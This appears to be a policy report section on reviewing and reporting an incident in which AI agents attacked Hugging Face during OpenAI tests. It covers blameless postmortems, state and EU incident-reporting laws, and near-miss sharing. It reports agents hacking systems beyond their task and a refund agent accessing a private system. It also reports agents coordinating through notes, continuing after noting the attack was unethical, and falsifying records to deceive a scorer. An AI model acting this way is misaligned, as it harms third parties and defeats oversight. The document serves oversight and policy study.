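*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends assuming that the people who run a system acted in good faith on the information they had. It warns that companies tend to blame whoever was nearest to the failure, even someone who had little control over it. When an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the woman. Blaming the on-call staff for the Hugging Face break-in would repeat that mistake.

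OpenAI as a company has a weaker claim. It decided to run the tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get and without monitors it already had. Its technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But the company's timeline shows an agent struggling with an impossible task on May 8 and agents leaving one another notes by May 13. Different teams knew about different parts, so the combination is easier to see now than it was then. The company is still responsible for bringing that knowledge together, and it still owes its victims an explanation and repairs.

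A company needs some protection for reporting incidents, or it will stop looking for them. A regulator could promise not to base a fine on a prompt report, as the FAA does for pilots, and still leave victims free to claim compensation.

In a blameless review, reviewers assume that the people involved meant well, because most employees do and because the assumption gets them to talk. Reviewers can't assume this about an AI model, because part of their job is to find out what the model tends to do in a given situation.

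The ticket company's refund agent logged in to the rail operator's private system. If a clerk had done this and any other clerk would have done the same, Reason's substitution test would excuse the clerk. The same result for the agent is a cause for concern, because every other copy will do the same. METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Each of them would pass the test, which for a model shows how widespread the fault is.

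Outside observers can also easily read good intentions into a model's behavior. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own postmortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was judging mainly by what it did on his company's systems. The agents' reasoning complicates his view, because some noted that the attack was outside their task or unethical but carried on, while others refused to take part.

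One half of the blameless method still applies well. Reviewers should keep asking what the agents were told, what they could see and what they expected, because those conditions explain a great deal. The refusals and the large effect of OpenAI's customer safeguards suggest that the same model behaves very differently in different surroundings. Reviewers who concluded only that the model was bad would miss this, just as reviewers who blamed GitLab's engineer would have missed the failing backups.

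Penalizing a model for misbehavior that its developers can see may teach it to hide the misbehavior rather than stop. Punishing staff can also lead them to hide mistakes, but the mechanism is different. Employees hide errors because they foresee the consequences, whereas a model can learn to hide misbehavior without foreseeing anything, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including misbehavior that the scoring software misses.

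One response is to keep some of the evidence out of training. METR writes that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. This is a little like sending pilots' reports to NASA instead of the FAA, because a record is more likely to stay accurate if nothing in it leads to a penalty. The agents in July wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, which suggests that the separation had worked so far.

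OpenAI's plan to reward models for stopping when a task is broken resembles thanking employees for reporting problems. It has a similar weakness, since a model could learn to call a task broken when it is just hard. The company can check for this by including tasks it knows are solvable.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and the two laws define the term in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

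- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

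The term "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

| Law | Deadline for a report |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours |
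| AI Act, Article 73 (European Union) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents |

These deadlines are strict but apply only to events that qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The only remaining ground for requiring a report is deception.

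They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's August report describes agents falsifying records to mislead the scoring software, which made the deception part of the definition easier to meet. OpenAI had also designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But it is still debatable whether misleading a scorer counts as getting around the developer's controls, and whether the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

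The definition is flawed because a company that must report only after it has established deception and a higher risk of catastrophe can avoid the duty by not investigating. In this case, the best evidence of deception came from an investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or reveals a failure of safeguards. The break-in meets all three conditions, and what the team at OpenAI saw in late May arguably does too.

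They also want the laws to cover models that the public cannot use, and to require more than a date and a short summary. Regulators could accept a brief notice at first and a full account later. The Hugging Face case supports this arrangement, since OpenAI announced the basic facts two days after its alert but needed another five weeks to publish its findings.

### Sharing near misses

A broad duty to report has a cost, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

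- Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange of knowledge between companies, researchers and governments.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a definition, usually because the law demands it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

The Forum treats the sharing of near misses as voluntary. Companies would share fewer strange results with competitors if doing so meant they also had to report them to a regulator. If the law required companies to report every anomaly, the serious ones might be overlooked.

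The Forum's members have an obvious interest in a narrow legal duty. Their argument is still reasonable, because Danish pilots reported less after a law merely gave the public access to their reports. But there is little public evidence that voluntary sharing works. The members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it does not describe any.

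On July 6, one day after opening its security incident, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the software, about the flaw its agents had used. Computer security has had routines for such reports for decades. The agents' habit of leaving one another messages might also have fallen under the Forum's agreement, which covers the ability of models to act on their own. But the leaders handling the incident had not grasped the importance of the messages, so the company could not warn others about them.

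Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI, although older dangerous industries have such systems. They also point out that definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that almost caused harm, while the EU's definition mostly requires actual harm. There is also no settled way to count repeated failures, so the July attack could count as one incident or 700.

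Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize their reports and combine several into one, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so readers would immediately recognize the source of a report about hundreds of agents attacking a website. Combining reports protects the source better but loses the detail that makes a near miss instructive.

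A neutral body could reduce this conflict. It would receive the full report in confidence, question the engineers, and publish only the lesson, such as that agents with impossible tasks tend to look for one another. It would need to accept reports from individual employees as well as companies, because the team that noticed the message board in May might have written to it before any manager saw why the board mattered. Like the American aviation scheme, it should have no power to punish and should refuse to protect anyone who hides deliberate harm. It would also need staff who can get a hazard fixed, so that a warning does not go unused as United's did in 1974.

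### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

A company could adopt Google's postmortem template, an escalation plan and a confidential reporting form within a month, but Kroll and colleagues warn against expecting too much from this. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that can be installed. In their view, safety culture grows out of how people in an organization work together and who holds power, and its elements do not have a predictable effect on risk.

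A company can appoint an official critic to argue against each launch, but experiments on teams found that such a role has little effect when colleagues regard the objections as a formality. The critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. In 2025, OpenAI's expert testers were free to say that the new model felt wrong, and the company released it anyway.

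Procedures can still be useful despite this warning. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend several, including investigations that aim to improve the system instead of blaming individuals. They argue that a culture can permit a junior employee to object, but that the objection succeeds only if the organization has already agreed to accept a short-term loss.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is an agreement of this kind. In June, on-call staff apparently considered whether they had to stop the test. Under the new rule, anyone who wants to continue after a severe alert must justify doing so. But if managers reprimand the first engineer who halts an expensive training run over a false alarm, the next engineer will probably find a reason to let the run continue.
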